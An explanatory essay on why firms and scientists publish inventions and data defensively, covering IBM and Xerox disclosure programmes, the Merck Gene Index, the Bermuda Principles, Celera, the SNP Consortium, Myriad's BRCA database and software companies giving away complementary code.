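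When one customer pays, the others benefit for free, so each would rather wait for another to pay. Suppose the markers cost 40 to produce and publishing them would save each of four drug companies an expected 16. Together they would save 64, so the project is worth doing, but no company would spend 40 alone to save 16.

A consortium can solve much of this problem. If the four companies split the cost, each pays 10 and gains 6. If one refused to join, the other three would pay about 13.3 each and gain about 2.7, so they might go ahead without it. If two refused, the remaining two would have to pay 20 each and would lose 4, so the project would collapse. An agreement under which nobody pays until enough companies have signed protects willing companies from having to cover too much of the cost, but a company may still stay out if it expects the others to go ahead. The ten drug companies that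 formed the SNP Consortium shared their costs, whereas Merck paid for its gene sequences alone, knowing that others would benefit.

Customers can also protect themselves by applying for patents. Merges quotes Epstein's argument that many firms applied for patents on gene fragments although they would have preferred all the fragments to stay in the public domain. No firm wanted to withdraw while others might succeed. Publishing a fragment before anyone claims it avoids this problem.

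### What IBM and Xerox did

The largest record of defensive publication comes from IBM, which was the dominant computer company for much of the time it published its Technical Disclosure Bulletin, so it is not a clear example of a lagging firm publishing to spoil a race. *Disclosure and Investment as Strategies in the Patent Race* reports evidence that IBM used disclosures to gain an edge in patent races. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings (2012), in *Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement*, argue instead that IBM published because the US government had made IBM's patents less valuable.

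In 1956 IBM settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing and future patents to anyone who applied in writing. Two years later it began publishing its Technical Disclosure Bulletin. IBM faced another American antitrust case from 1969 to 1982, and the European Commission opened one in 1980. The company could not easily use patents to keep competitors out, but publishing its inventions at least prevented others from patenting them and charging IBM to use them.

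In the worked example, if antitrust pressure cuts the value of the patent from 100 to 30, a leader with a 0.8 chance of winning expects only 14 from racing. It would do better to publish and earn 15.

Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings used a different model, in which a company that patents a larger share of its inventions is more likely to face an antitrust case. Let *M* be the profit from a patented invention, *D* the profit from a published one, *C* the penalty if the government acts, and *z* the chance of action if the company patents everything. The most profitable share to patent is

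(*M* − *D*) / 2*z*(*M* − *D* + *C*).

If patenting everything makes action certain (*z* = 1) and the penalty is zero, the company should patent half of its inventions, because a case would cost it the extra profit from its patents. If *M* is 100 and *D* is 15, a penalty of 85 lowers the share to a quarter.

In 1958 IBM filed for patents on 378 inventions and published 119 others, or 24% of the total. By 1967 it was publishing 72%. The number it published jumped again around 1970, just after the third case began, and peaked at 4,229 in 1990, when IBM patented only about one invention in five.

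The main statistical test covered 1958 to 1982 and allowed for changes in IBM's workforce and research spending. The share of inventions that IBM published was about 19 percentage points higher during the third antitrust case than before it. A comparison of individual researchers with their own earlier records showed a rise of 10.6 points.

These results are consistent with the antitrust explanation but do not rule out others. The main test has only 25 yearly observations from one company, and it cannot separate the effect of the antitrust case from that of anything else that changed at IBM around 1969. IBM's reward system also encouraged publication. A patent earned an inventor three points towards a career award, a disclosure earned one and a scientific paper earned none. Former research directors told Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings that inventors seemed to prefer disclosures because patents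 took much longer. The antitrust explanation also has to account for why disclosures kept rising for eight years after the American case ended, which Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings attribute to the European case and the reward system.

The same data help test Merges's suggestion that companies traditionally published only their leftovers. Inventors with at least one very highly cited patent made up 9.5% of those who published in the bulletin but produced 21.5% of its disclosures. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings take this as evidence that IBM published valuable work. The evidence is weak, though, because a productive inventor is likely to have more inventions of every quality, including some not worth patenting.

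IBM's disclosures do not seem to have kept competitors away either. Most new disk-drive companies entered the market between 1977 and 1984, while IBM was publishing heavily on disk drives. Even more might have entered without the disclosures, but there is little evidence here that a leader's publications deter rivals.

Xerox followed a similar course. In 1975 it settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission by agreeing to license its copier patents to competitors cheaply or for free. The next year it started a disclosure programme and published 456 inventions, almost as many as the 460 it patented. It labelled each one with the category that the US patent office would have used, which suggests it might otherwise have patented them. In 2000, long after the case had ended, Xerox published only 21 inventions and filed 1,028 patent applications.

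## Why did genome scientists and drug companies give their data away?

IBM and Xerox began publishing inventions after governments had made their patents less useful. In human genetics, a government agency led the rush for patents, and its applications alarmed some of the scientists and companies that later gave their own data away.

### The government applies for patents

In June 1991 Craig Venter, Mark Adams and their colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a quick way of finding human genes. They read only a short piece of each gene, called an expressed sequence tag (EST), which was enough to identify the gene as active. They had done this for the genes behind 600 proteins in the brain, often without knowing what the genes did. According to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of data sharing in genomics, NIH's technology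 transfer office filed for patents the day before the team submitted its first paper.

NIH's patent applications claimed much more than the team had sequenced. Eisenberg notes that they covered the full coding sequence of each gene, as well as smaller parts of it that might not include the published fragment.

Bernadine Healy, then NIH's director, defended the filings as a way to get the discoveries used. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 had encouraged research institutions to patent publicly funded discoveries, on the theory that no company will pay to turn a laboratory finding into a drug unless it can keep competitors out. The argument depended on companies wanting such protection, but the American drug and biotechnology industries were unenthusiastic. James Watson, who ran NIH's genome centre, hated the applications, partly because they could make the public genome project less valuable. He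 resigned after falling out with Healy over them.

The US patent office rejected the claims in 1992. Healy's successor, Harold Varmus, dropped them in 1994 after taking advice from Eisenberg and Merges, so both scholars had a part in the events they later analysed. The quarrel had meanwhile reached Britain, where the Medical Research Council, a government funder, suspended access to its own gene fragments for a time and was determined to file defensive patents while NIH's applications were pending.

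### Databases for sale

Venter left NIH in 1992 to run a non-profit laboratory, The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR). The investors who funded it also founded Human Genome Sciences to turn TIGR's results into products. Eisenberg reports that the British drug company SmithKline Beecham agreed to pay Human Genome Sciences $125 million for three years of exclusive access to its database.

A Californian firm, Incyte, built a competing database and sold access to any company that would pay. Pfizer and Upjohn each signed a deal worth $20–25 million, part of which went to buying Incyte shares. Like Human Genome Sciences, Incyte relied mainly on contracts and secrecy rather than patents. A drug company that needed the data, as Merck did in 1994, could pay Incyte's price but could not use the database that SmithKline had bought.

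### Merck pays for a free alternative

Merck announced in September 1994 that it would fund a public collection of ESTs, called the Merck Gene Index. Robert Waterston's centre at Washington University did the sequencing. According to Human Genome News' *Collaborations Multiply Research, Commercial Benefits* (1996), an item signed by a Merck scientist, the centre planned to read both ends of more than 150,000 cloned pieces of human genes. It checked each sequence for contamination, added notes on similar known sequences and sent it straight to a public database. Maxson Jones and colleagues say the deadline was 48 hours. By early 1996 the project had supplied over 220,000 sequences, more than three quarters of the human ESTs in that database.

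Merck told BioWorld only that it was spending "several million" dollars. Eisenberg puts the figure at under $10 million, less than half of what Pfizer or Upjohn committed to Incyte. Merck paid so little because NIH had already equipped the centre and because Merck could get other materials at nominal cost, while the owner of a private database would have paid a premium for them. Publishing was therefore a cheap way for Merck to get the data for its own use.

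Merck did not get the results any sooner than its competitors, and Human Genome News stressed that nobody had advance access. Maxson Jones and colleagues explain that Merck paid for the work through a non-profit arrangement, which obliged it to show that it had no special access.

Merck's executives presented the project as good for both science and Merck. One of them, Keith Elliston, told BioWorld that the lack of such information was close to impeding research. Alan Williamson, a vice president for research, told BioWorld that some people "view genes as currency". He worried that if firms won broad patents on genes nobody yet understood, a company studying many genes at once would need permission from many owners.

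Randy Scott, Incyte's head of research, said Merck was a couple of years behind Pfizer and SmithKline and wanted to "play the role of spoiler". Shares in Human Genome Sciences fell by about 8% on the day Merck announced its plan. But the genomics companies that spoke to BioCentury for *Merck's move met with disdain* (1994) dismissed the plan as too late to do them much harm, and seven of Incyte's first eight subscribers signed up after the announcement.

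Merck had some effect on its rivals' terms. The following week Human Genome Sciences announced that academic scientists could soon use the TIGR database for free. One of its executives told BioWorld that the stir over Merck had partly prompted the announcement, although work on the plan had started three months earlier. Access to the whole database would still come with licensing conditions.

Eisenberg later suggested that Merck may also have hoped to create prior art that would defeat patents on the complete genes. If so, it started late, since Human Genome Sciences said in 1994 that it had already filed for patents on more than 70 full-length genes. Nobody outside that company could see which ones, because the United States then kept applications secret until it granted the patents. Merck acted more like a customer who wanted a cheap research tool than a competitor racing for patents. But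 customers also have reasons to defeat patents, and Merck would have published the same sequences with either goal.

### The meeting in Bermuda

Waterston also led the American half of a project to sequence the DNA of the nematode worm *C. elegans*. John Sulston led the British half from the Sanger Centre near Cambridge. In February 1996 they proposed that the Human Genome Project release its data as the worm project did.

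They made the proposal at a meeting of about 50 scientists and officials in Bermuda. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity that paid for the Sanger Centre's human sequencing, was the main sponsor. Since 1992 American funders had given genome laboratories six months to release their data. Sulston now wrote on a whiteboard that the large centres should automatically post every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters on their websites, "preferably daily", and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately.

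These became known as the Bermuda Principles. *Bermuda's Legacy* (Contreras, 2010) summarises them as a requirement to release all sequence data within 24 hours, which is how most people remember them. But the participants intended a looser rule. Mark Guyer, an NIH official, wrote afterwards that weekly release might be enough. The Sanger Centre had been posting its data weekly the month before the meeting.

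Several people objected that scientists needed time to check their work. One participant said that many in the room were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis". Maynard Olson, a leading genome scientist who boycotted the meeting, said that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to tell whether its machine was running properly. Venter and Adams argued in the journal *Science* that laboratories were free to publish nightly but should not all be required to.

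The participants voted by a show of hands. According to the official reports, the vote was unanimous, but Francis Collins, who ran NIH's genome centre, wrote both "endorsed unanimously" and "I think we agreed" in his notes. Olson later doubted that there was even a majority.

### Who could enforce the rule

Michael Morgan, who hosted the meeting for the Wellcome Trust, recalled in *New Paradigms in Industry* (2003) that the policy was "a grassroots movement" and that the funders had not imposed it. The idea did come from scientists, but most people at the meeting had no authority to commit their governments. Maxson Jones and colleagues argue that the policy survived because the Wellcome Trust and NIH, which together paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, supported it.

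The Trust soon made rapid release a condition of its human sequencing grants, and so did NIH in April 1996. NIH could not forbid its scientists to apply for patents, because the Bayh–Dole Act gave them that right. NIH never used the legal procedure for making an exception to the Act. Instead, it said that raw sequence was unsuitable for patenting and that it would watch for grantees who tried to patent large blocks of it. The sequencing centres seem to have complied voluntarily.

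The scientists also put pressure on each other. A centre had to register the regions it planned to sequence, and from 1997 it could claim only about three times as much as it had released the year before. Elbert Branscomb of the US Department of Energy called the system "punishment by public humiliation".

Other governments had rules that conflicted with daily release. In Germany, scientists could keep data confidential for up to six months, after which a group of eight drug and chemical companies got three months of privileged access. Collins and a Department of Energy official wrote to the German research ministry in March 1997 that if this continued, Germany would not in fact be taking part in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing group, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish at once. By early 1998 the ministry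 had exempted the sequencing group, but it kept the rule for other laboratories until 2004. The ministry told Maxson Jones and colleagues in 2013 that it could not trace any patent to the privileged access.

Japan's science agency reviewed finished sequences before release, which could delay them by up to six months, and foreign scientists suspected the agency was looking for genes to patent. After a similar letter in 1998, Japan allowed its main human sequencing team to follow the Bermuda Principles under an unwritten agreement. France's national centre released its own human sequences daily but did not require its outside partners to do the same, because the research ministry wanted patents from its investment. All three countries had permitted daily release without adopting it as national policy.

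The conflict was sharper in countries such as Germany, where scientists had no grace period for patenting a gene they had already published.

### Was it meant to defeat patents?

Eisenberg thought the rule that scientists must publish sequences within a day seemed partly intended to prevent patents. It leaves them little time to file an application, and the published sequence becomes prior art against everyone else. She also pointed to NIH's policy of discouraging patents on raw sequence. But she conceded that the rule would also make sense simply as a way to give scientists the data quickly.

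Maxson Jones and colleagues trace the practice of releasing data early to the worm project. In the 1980s Sulston's group sent maps of the worm's DNA to other laboratories on magnetic tape, so that they could find errors and avoid doing the same work twice. From 1992 Sulston and Waterston released finished sequences as soon as they were ready, and in early 1994 they began offering unfinished ones to other worm scientists. By the end of that year better software had made rough data reliable enough to post daily. Patents can hardly explain these habits, because worm genes had almost no commercial value. The Wellcome Trust had declined to fund the worm sequencing because it lacked obvious medical uses.

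But the worm project doesn't settle why scientists released their data, because Sulston and Waterston began daily release just as they were taking up human DNA. Waterston recalled that the move to human DNA may have helped trigger daily release. Sulston's laboratory was then working with scientists racing to find *BRCA2*, a breast cancer gene that others wanted to patent, and he persuaded these collaborators to accept immediate release. Sulston was also a socialist who disliked private claims on genes.

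Patents came up in Bermuda. In the transcript, one participant says they wanted immediate release "for reasons of coordination as well as", and another speaker cuts in before the second reason is given. Collins's notes from the meeting include the line "No patenting of genomic sequence & fundamental info". Morgan remembered that Wellcome Trust leaders questioned the policy until somebody warned that outsiders might take the data and patent them. None of this appears in the best-known published version of the policy, which is in the archive of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The purpose stated there was to encourage research and to keep the large centres from gaining a "privileged position" over the data.

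The centres needed to see each other's data to coordinate their work, but they could have done that through a private database. They shared the data with everyone else because of concern about privileged access. Blocking gene patents would have required a different sequencing plan. Olson pointed out that the project read long stretches of DNA without going for the genes first, which he called "the worst possible technical strategy" for that purpose. Merck's project, by contrast, read only genes.

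None of these aims required a 24-hour deadline either. Scientists mapping the mouse genome had just moved from releasing data every 90 days to every 30. The evidence suggests that daily release began as a way to run a large project and that fear of patents helped persuade the project's funders. Eisenberg had called patents only one factor, so her account and the later history differ mainly in emphasis.

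### Celera enters the race

In May 1998 Venter announced plans for a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome sooner and more cheaply than the public project. It would use new machines that could run around the clock, and would skip the mapping stage by using computers to fit the sequenced pieces together. Celera would sell subscriptions to its database, patent a limited number of important genes and release data every three months.

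Venter had sometimes supported open data. At TIGR he had fought against Human Genome Sciences, which wanted to keep sequences private for at least a year, and had pointed to Merck's free data to argue for publishing his own. In 1997 TIGR gave up $38 million in payments to end its arrangement with the company. By Venter's account, TIGR made the largest public deposit of DNA sequence in history the next day.

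Celera also had a commercial reason to promise free access to the raw sequence. Eisenberg points out that scientists would not credit a company with sequencing the genome if they could not inspect the result. Subscribers would still pay for earlier access, notes on what the genes did, and software.

The announcement threatened the public project. Venter suggested that its leaders sequence the mouse genome instead, and in June a committee of the US House of Representatives asked whether the federal programme had become redundant. The Wellcome Trust, which was already considering doubling the Sanger Centre's funding, approved the increase. The public project moved its target for a finished genome from 2005 to 2003 and aimed for a rough draft by 2001. It concentrated the work in five large centres, which bought the same machines that Celera was using.

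Daily release became one of the project's main defences. Scientists had adopted the rule to organise their work, and now used it to argue that the public should keep paying for the project. Collins told the House committee that Celera's promise to give its data away was not binding and that the company's shareholders might later decide against it. Waterston believes the Bermuda Principles would have mattered less without Celera.

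The rule also helped the competitor, Celera, which could download the public data as they appeared and used them in its own version of the genome. Celera never made its own quarterly releases. If the public scientists had cared only about winning, they would have had good reason to publish later. But by then they could hardly have stopped without losing their best argument for public money.

On 14 March 2000, soon after talks on combining the two efforts collapsed, President Bill Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, issued a joint statement. They said that scientists everywhere should have free access to raw data on the human genome, and they praised the public project's release policy. They also said that patents on gene-based inventions would be important in developing new medicines.

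Many investors took the statement as an attack on all gene patents, partly because the White House press secretary had misunderstood it. Jones (2000), in *Are We for Sale*, reports that the Nasdaq biotechnology index fell by 12.5% and the American Stock Exchange's by 13.2%. The fall shows that investors thought much of the companies' value depended on patents, but it is poor evidence that the two governments wanted to hurt the companies. Drafts of the statement show that Clinton's science advisers had foreseen the misunderstanding and wanted to make clear that free raw data would lead to more patentable inventions.

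### The SNP Consortium

In April 1999, while Celera and the public project were still racing, ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust set up the SNP Consortium to find and map one-letter differences in human DNA. Its members included Bayer, Novartis, Roche, Pfizer and SmithKline Beecham, and IBM and Motorola also joined. SmithKline had earlier bought exclusive access to the Human Genome Sciences database, and Pfizer subscribed to Incyte's, so neither can have objected to private data in principle. They were willing to buy it when it suited them, but also to fund public data when they could share the cost. Motorola wanted to make chips that carried the markers, and free markers would increase demand for them.

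Morgan says that the companies first joined together to save money. The drug company Glaxo had estimated that a map of 150,000 markers would cost $250 million, and every large drug company would have needed its own. The consortium had a budget of $44 million. It set out to find 300,000 markers and found 1.8 million. Morgan gives the target as Glaxo's 150,000 and counts only the markers that the consortium mapped, which he puts at between 1.25 million and 1.5 million. On his lower figure, each mapped marker cost about $35, compared with nearly $1,700 in Glaxo's estimate. Sharing the cost does not reduce the total, so most of this difference must have come from cheaper methods or an estimate that was too high.

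The companies had a legal reason to publish as well, because keeping the map among themselves might have broken American antitrust law. They also expected to use the markers in tests that predict how patients respond to a drug. Eisenberg reports that they hoped regulators would approve such tests more readily if any scientist could check the markers.

The companies also worried about patents. According to Morgan, they saw a risk that somebody would download the data, claim rights over them and sell them back to the members. Executives did not want to tell their boards that they had paid for the same information twice.

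The consortium waited about three months between finding a marker and publishing it so that it could first work out where in the genome the marker lay. If it had published when it knew only that a one-letter difference existed, a private company could have combined the marker with its own data, located it and tried to patent the more complete result. Eisenberg gives a similar example in which a university publishes part of a gene, and a company that already has the other part combines the two and can then apply for a patent that neither part alone would have supported.

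The consortium relied on Statutory Invention Registrations to protect the markers from the day of filing, because leaving them unprotected until their release would have been dangerous. It then released the mapped markers in quarterly batches, to members and outsiders at the same time.

Secrecy also meant that for three months competitors could not add the new markers to their own collections or tell which ones the consortium had already found. A company deciding whether to patent a marker therefore could not be sure the consortium hadn't found it first. The delay hurt scientists who needed markers immediately and could get them only from private collections. The public genome project published its data at once, even though this helped Celera. Eisenberg suggests the two groups chose differently because the public project existed to promote research, while the consortium was more concerned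 with keeping its markers free of patents.

### How much the record can tell

The SNP Consortium's motives are the easiest to establish because it wrote its reasons into its policy. For the Bermuda meeting, historians have a transcript, handwritten notes and internal memos, which show people making arguments about patents that the published statement omits. Historians also rely on interviews from about 15 years later, and witnesses' memories conflict, for example on whether Venter was still in Bermuda when Sulston and Waterston made their proposal.

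The evidence on Merck is weaker, and comes mostly from executives speaking to reporters, competitors with their own businesses to protect, and later commentators. It shows that Merck wanted cheap data and disliked its rivals' terms, but not whether Merck would have published the same sequences if it had been two years ahead of SmithKline instead of two years behind.

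## Did releasing the genome keep it from being owned?

*Limits on Patentability in Life Sciences* (Lee, Waxman and colleagues, 2005) reports that the US patent office had granted only five patents on ESTs by March 2000. Merck had been publishing free gene sequences for five years by then, but this probably doesn't explain the low number, because companies were still applying in huge numbers. The office had received applications covering more than a million ESTs, and one estimate put the total from just two firms, Incyte and Hyseq, at over two million. These firms evidently did not think publication had ruined their chances.

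### The patent office raises its standard

To get an American patent, an invention must be useful, new and not obvious. Under the patent office's 1995 guidelines, an applicant only had to name one particular use that a person skilled in the field would find credible to show that an invention was useful. ESTs could pass this test, because scientists use them to find genes and to mark positions on chromosomes even when they don't know what the genes do. In 1998 John Doll, who was in charge of examining biotechnology patents, called ESTs "clearly patentable subject matter".

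The office then reversed course under pressure from the public and the Clinton administration. Its interim guidelines of 1999, which it made final in January 2001, required a use that was "specific, substantial, and credible". A specific use is particular to the claimed sequence, so identifying its own gene isn't enough, since every EST can do that. A substantial use is a real-world use, which excludes further research to discover what the gene does. The great majority of ESTs come from genes of unknown function, so they don't meet either requirement. Applications fell sharply from about the time of the interim guidelines.

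Lee and colleagues were patent lawyers who thought that ESTs deserved patents and that only Congress could raise the standard, so they had a reason to stress the office's role. But the timing supports them, and so does the rule itself, under which the office would have refused a patent on a company's secret EST of unknown function just as readily as on one from Merck's collection. Prior art can therefore explain little of the decline. In September 2005 the federal appeals court for patent cases upheld the office's standard in a case about five maize ESTs from Monsanto.

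The public scientists may have had more influence by criticizing patents than by publishing data. After NIH dropped its own patent applications, it issued statements condemning patents on ESTs.

### Patents on whole genes

The new standard still allowed patents on complete genes with known functions. Eisenberg judged in 2000 that, under American law, publishing raw human DNA would not prevent patents on genes that somebody later found within it. Raw sequence is a string of letters that doesn't show where the genes are or what they do, so a company that located a gene and tied it to a disease would still have something new to claim. She thought the position in Europe was less certain, because countries had yet to settle how they would apply a 1998 directive on biotechnology patents.

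Eisenberg also doubted that Merck's ESTs would defeat patents on the corresponding full genes. She cited two appeals court rulings from the 1990s, one of which held that a known general method for finding a gene did not make the gene's exact sequence obvious. On that reasoning, a gene could still be patentable even if a published fragment led a competent scientist straight to it.

Later events fit her judgement. In 2005 Kyle Jensen and Fiona Murray reported in *Science* that 20% of human genes were associated with patents, according to Park, Cook-Deegan and Rai's *Patenting and Licensing in Genomics*. The legal scholar Christopher Holman replied that these patents restricted research much less than the figure implied. Some also came from applications filed before the genome was public, so the count doesn't show how many patents publication prevented, only that it left room for many.

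### What Celera's terms cost

The public project was more effective against Celera's control of the sequence itself. Celera stopped sequencing when it published its draft genome in 2001, and by 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in that draft. For up to two years, Celera therefore held some genes that nobody else had sequenced. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, used this interval to measure how much exclusivity had held back later research.

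Celera relied on contracts to protect these genes. It also applied for gene patents, but the patent office did not grant most of them. Anyone could view the draft on Celera's website or get it on a free DVD after agreeing not to commercialise it or pass it on. Academic scientists could use it for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year, universities paid $7,500–15,000 for each laboratory, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Customers knew that the public project would soon release the same genes for free, but the two-year wait still allowed Celera to charge them. Venter said that they "didn't want to wait for it".

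Williams identified 1,682 genes, about 6% of all known human genes, that Celera had sequenced first. She compared them with the genes that entered the public databases in 2001 and that Celera had never held.

| | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of genes | 1,682 | 2,851 |
| Average publications per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
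| Genes with a well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

If Celera's genes had done as well as the others, there would have been about 1,400 more publications and 40 more diagnostic tests.

But Celera's genes may have been less interesting to begin with. Part of the public effort had targeted genes with known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera was more likely to be first to sequence the rest. Williams checked this by counting the papers published about each gene between 1970 and 2000, and found fewer for Celera's genes. When she adjusted for this, the gap in later publications shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, and the gap in diagnostic tests from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4. More than half of the raw difference in publications was therefore due to which genes Celera held, not the terms it imposed.

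She then followed the same genes over time, so that lasting differences between genes could not affect the result. Publications about a Celera gene rose in the first year after it entered the public domain and stayed higher. If scientists had only been holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended, publications should have risen briefly and then fallen.

Williams's cleanest test used only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the earlier literature did not predict which genes had to wait. Both groups soon had similar numbers of papers published about them each year. The genes released in 2003 were still less likely to have a known link to a trait, but the gap was statistically significant only in some years. Williams could not rule out that the extra year under Celera's terms caused a permanent loss of one year's research.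 NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* (2011), which summarizes an earlier draft of her paper, gives a possible reason why a gene that starts late stays behind, which is that discoveries about a gene become cheaper as knowledge of it builds up.

Williams puts the overall loss at 20–30%, but her separate estimates vary more widely. The reduction in publications is about 12% with her fullest set of controls and about 45% when she follows the same genes over time. All of them show a loss, so it is reasonable to conclude that the terms did harm, but how much is uncertain.

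Celera's terms exempted academics but may still have put them off. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her graduate students. Others hoped to turn their research into products, which would have required a licence. A company with an idea for a test had to describe it to Celera during negotiations, and Celera was developing gene-based products of its own.

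Williams's estimates take Celera's entry as given, and she does not claim that it did harm overall. Celera may have pushed the public project to finish sooner, which would have brought forward research on every gene, and it might not have entered without the prospect of selling data. She also cannot rule out that scientists who avoided Celera's genes worked on others instead, in which case total research fell by less than her estimates imply. She suggests that a government or another buyer could have paid Celera to put its genes in the public domain at once.

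### Why gene patents seem to have done less harm

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, later found no comparable effect from gene patents, which on average made no important difference to later research or commercial investment. They matched the gene sequences in patent applications with later research and investment. They found that patented genes had been more valuable than other genes even before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison would have made patents appear to encourage research. They therefore compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, and also used the fact that some examiners grant patents more readily than others.

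These findings can both be true, because a patent and a contract like Celera's restrict different things. A patent publishes the gene's sequence, so scientists can read it and work on it, and many take little notice of whether somebody holds a patent. Celera's contract restricted access to the sequence itself, and scientists had to accept its terms before seeing it. Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, which may disclose just as much. They therefore measured the effect of the right to exclude, while Williams's earlier study measured the combined effect of that right and restricted access.

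If both results hold, the public project helped research mainly by giving everybody the data, and would have done so even if it had not blocked any patents. This casts some doubt on the SNP Consortium's three-month delay, because early access seems to matter a good deal and patents, on average, seem to matter less. But the consortium's members worried about having to pay for the markers, and neither study measured what gene patents cost the firms and patients who had to pay. A few patents could also have done serious harm even if the average effect was small.

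### What the secretive side gains

Even when publishing data succeeds, it gives a secretive rival the advantage Eisenberg saw, because the rival can add the open data to its own. Celera did this on a large scale. Sequencing machines read DNA in short random pieces, so a laboratory has to cover the genome several times to fit the pieces together. In its 2001 paper in *Science*, Celera reported that it had covered the genome about five times with its own machines and added public data equivalent to almost three more. More than a third of its data therefore came from its competitors. Eisenberg reports that some public scientists were indignant that Celera might claim to have completed the genome using their data without naming them as authors. They could not use Celera's data in the same way, because Celera did not allow anyone to redistribute it. Venter justified this by saying that competitors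 would otherwise repackage and sell it.

Even so, Celera's advantage lasted only until the public project had sequenced the same genes. A secretive rival gains much more if it can use public data to obtain a patent, because a patent lasts far longer.

The International HapMap Project, which began in 2002, mapped which SNPs people tend to inherit together in blocks, called haplotypes. Like the SNP Consortium, its organisers worried that companies would add private data to the public data and patent the result, such as a block linked to a disease. They therefore required anyone who wanted the detailed data to accept an online licence. Users promised not to restrict other people's access through patents, and to share the data only with people who had accepted the same terms.

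The licence worked much like copyleft, but it was a contract that restricted redistribution, like Celera's. It bound only people who accepted it, and it kept the data out of other public databases, which share their data without conditions. The project dropped the licence in December 2004, once it had published enough data for researchers to work out the blocks directly. By then the blocks were largely public knowledge, so they would have been harder to patent. It is difficult to say whether the licence prevented any patents before then, since a company it deterred would have had little reason to say so.

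### Myriad's private database

Myriad Genetics, a company in Salt Lake City, held patents on *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, genes in which certain changes, called variants, greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. According to PLOS, Myriad was the only provider of tests for these genes in the United States for 17 years and charged more than $3,000 for a full test. As it tested more patients, Myriad learned more about which variants were dangerous, and competitors could not reproduce that data by sequencing the genome.

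Anyone can look up the normal sequence of both genes, but that does not tell a patient whether her variant is harmful. In about 3–7% of cases the laboratory cannot tell either, according to The Forward's *Genetics Lab Refuses To Share Data That Could Save Lives*. The best way to reduce that share is to compare many patients with the same variant, and Myriad had by far the most patients.

Myriad stopped contributing to a public database in 2004. Its staff said that public databases were badly curated and could do more harm than good. But *Choosing a BRCA Genetic Testing Laboratory* cites an account in which Myriad disclosed that it had stopped in order to keep the data as a trade secret. Citeline's *Myriad Wields Proprietary Database To Protect Testing Market* reported that, while Myriad's patents were still in force, its president, Mark Capone, made clear that the company would use its database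 to fend off cheaper competitors once the patents expired or a court overturned them.

In June 2013 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA. The ruling ended a kind of gene patent that the genome's free release had not eliminated, although such patents remain possible in Europe. The legal scholar Jacob Sherkow argued in 2024 that the ruling's effect on patents had been modest, according to the University of Illinois. About a dozen competitors began to sell cheaper *BRCA* tests. Myriad sued several companies over its surviving patents, but *Myriad After Myriad* argued that the company's growing reliance on its data might matter more in the long run. Myriad had built its database from patients who came to it because of its patents, and the database remained secret after the ruling.

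Other laboratories and scientists tried to rebuild Myriad's data in ClinVar, a free archive of genetic variants at the US National Institutes of Health. Myriad had to send each patient a report that listed the variant and usually whether it was harmful, so it could not keep its conclusions entirely secret. The Sharing Clinical Reports Project collected these reports from clinics and patients and submitted the results to ClinVar. This recovered many of Myriad's conclusions, but not the family histories and other evidence behind them. Patients also filed a complaint with the US government to establish that laboratories must give them full test results on request, according to Scientific American's *Myriad Genetics Embroiled in Breast-Cancer Data Fight*. The insurer Aetna said it preferred laboratories that shared their data.

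Myriad argued that ClinVar was too unreliable to guide treatment. Its chief medical officer, Johnathan Lancaster, said in GenomeWeb's *Genomic Variant Data Sharing Gains Support* (2018) that laboratories disagreed about 17% of the variants in ClinVar. *Myriad study shows discrepancies in ClinVar database for hereditary cancer classification* (Ford, 2017) reports that a study by Myriad and a Northwestern University researcher found conflicting ClinVar classifications for more than 26% of 4,250 *BRCA* variants. Such conflicts are a problem for doctors, but they are visible only because several laboratories publish their conclusions on the same variant. Myriad's database had one contributor, so it could not reveal such disagreements, and outsiders could not check it.

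In 2023, around the tenth anniversary of the ruling, Myriad announced that it would share the variant data it had kept secret and that it now opposed patents on naturally occurring DNA. The American Civil Liberties Union had brought the case against Myriad, and its Florida affiliate took the statement as an admission that the Court had been right. Later that year Myriad opened a registry with data on more than a million patients, which researchers can analyse through an online platform.

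Myriad has been slower to release its *BRCA* data to the public. According to ClinVar's *Myriad Genetics, Inc*, the company had submitted 15,099 entries by April 2024, but only 119 were for *BRCA1* and 185 for *BRCA2*. By comparison, 1,549 were for *APC*, a gene linked to colon cancer. The *BRCA* entries equaled about 7% of the number of *BRCA* variants Myriad had examined in its own study seven years earlier.

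## Why have software companies given away code?

The drug companies that paid for free gene data wanted a cheap input for their own research. Similarly, software companies have often given away code because it is a complement to something they sell. The programmer Joel Spolsky explained the economics in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002), where he argued that most companies spending heavily on open source did so because it was good business.

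### Making a complement cheap

Spolsky concluded that a company should try to drive down the price of whatever its customers have to buy alongside its own product. If that other product is software, its price can fall to zero, because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make.

In an example with invented numbers, businesses will pay up to 1,000 for a working server, which needs a machine and an operating system. One company builds the machines for 600 each, and a rival sells the only suitable operating system for 300. The company can charge at most 700 for a machine, so it earns 100 on each. If an equally good operating system were free, the company could charge up to 1,000 and earn 400. On 100,000 machines a year, it would earn an extra 30 million, so spending 50 million to create the free system would pay off in under two years.

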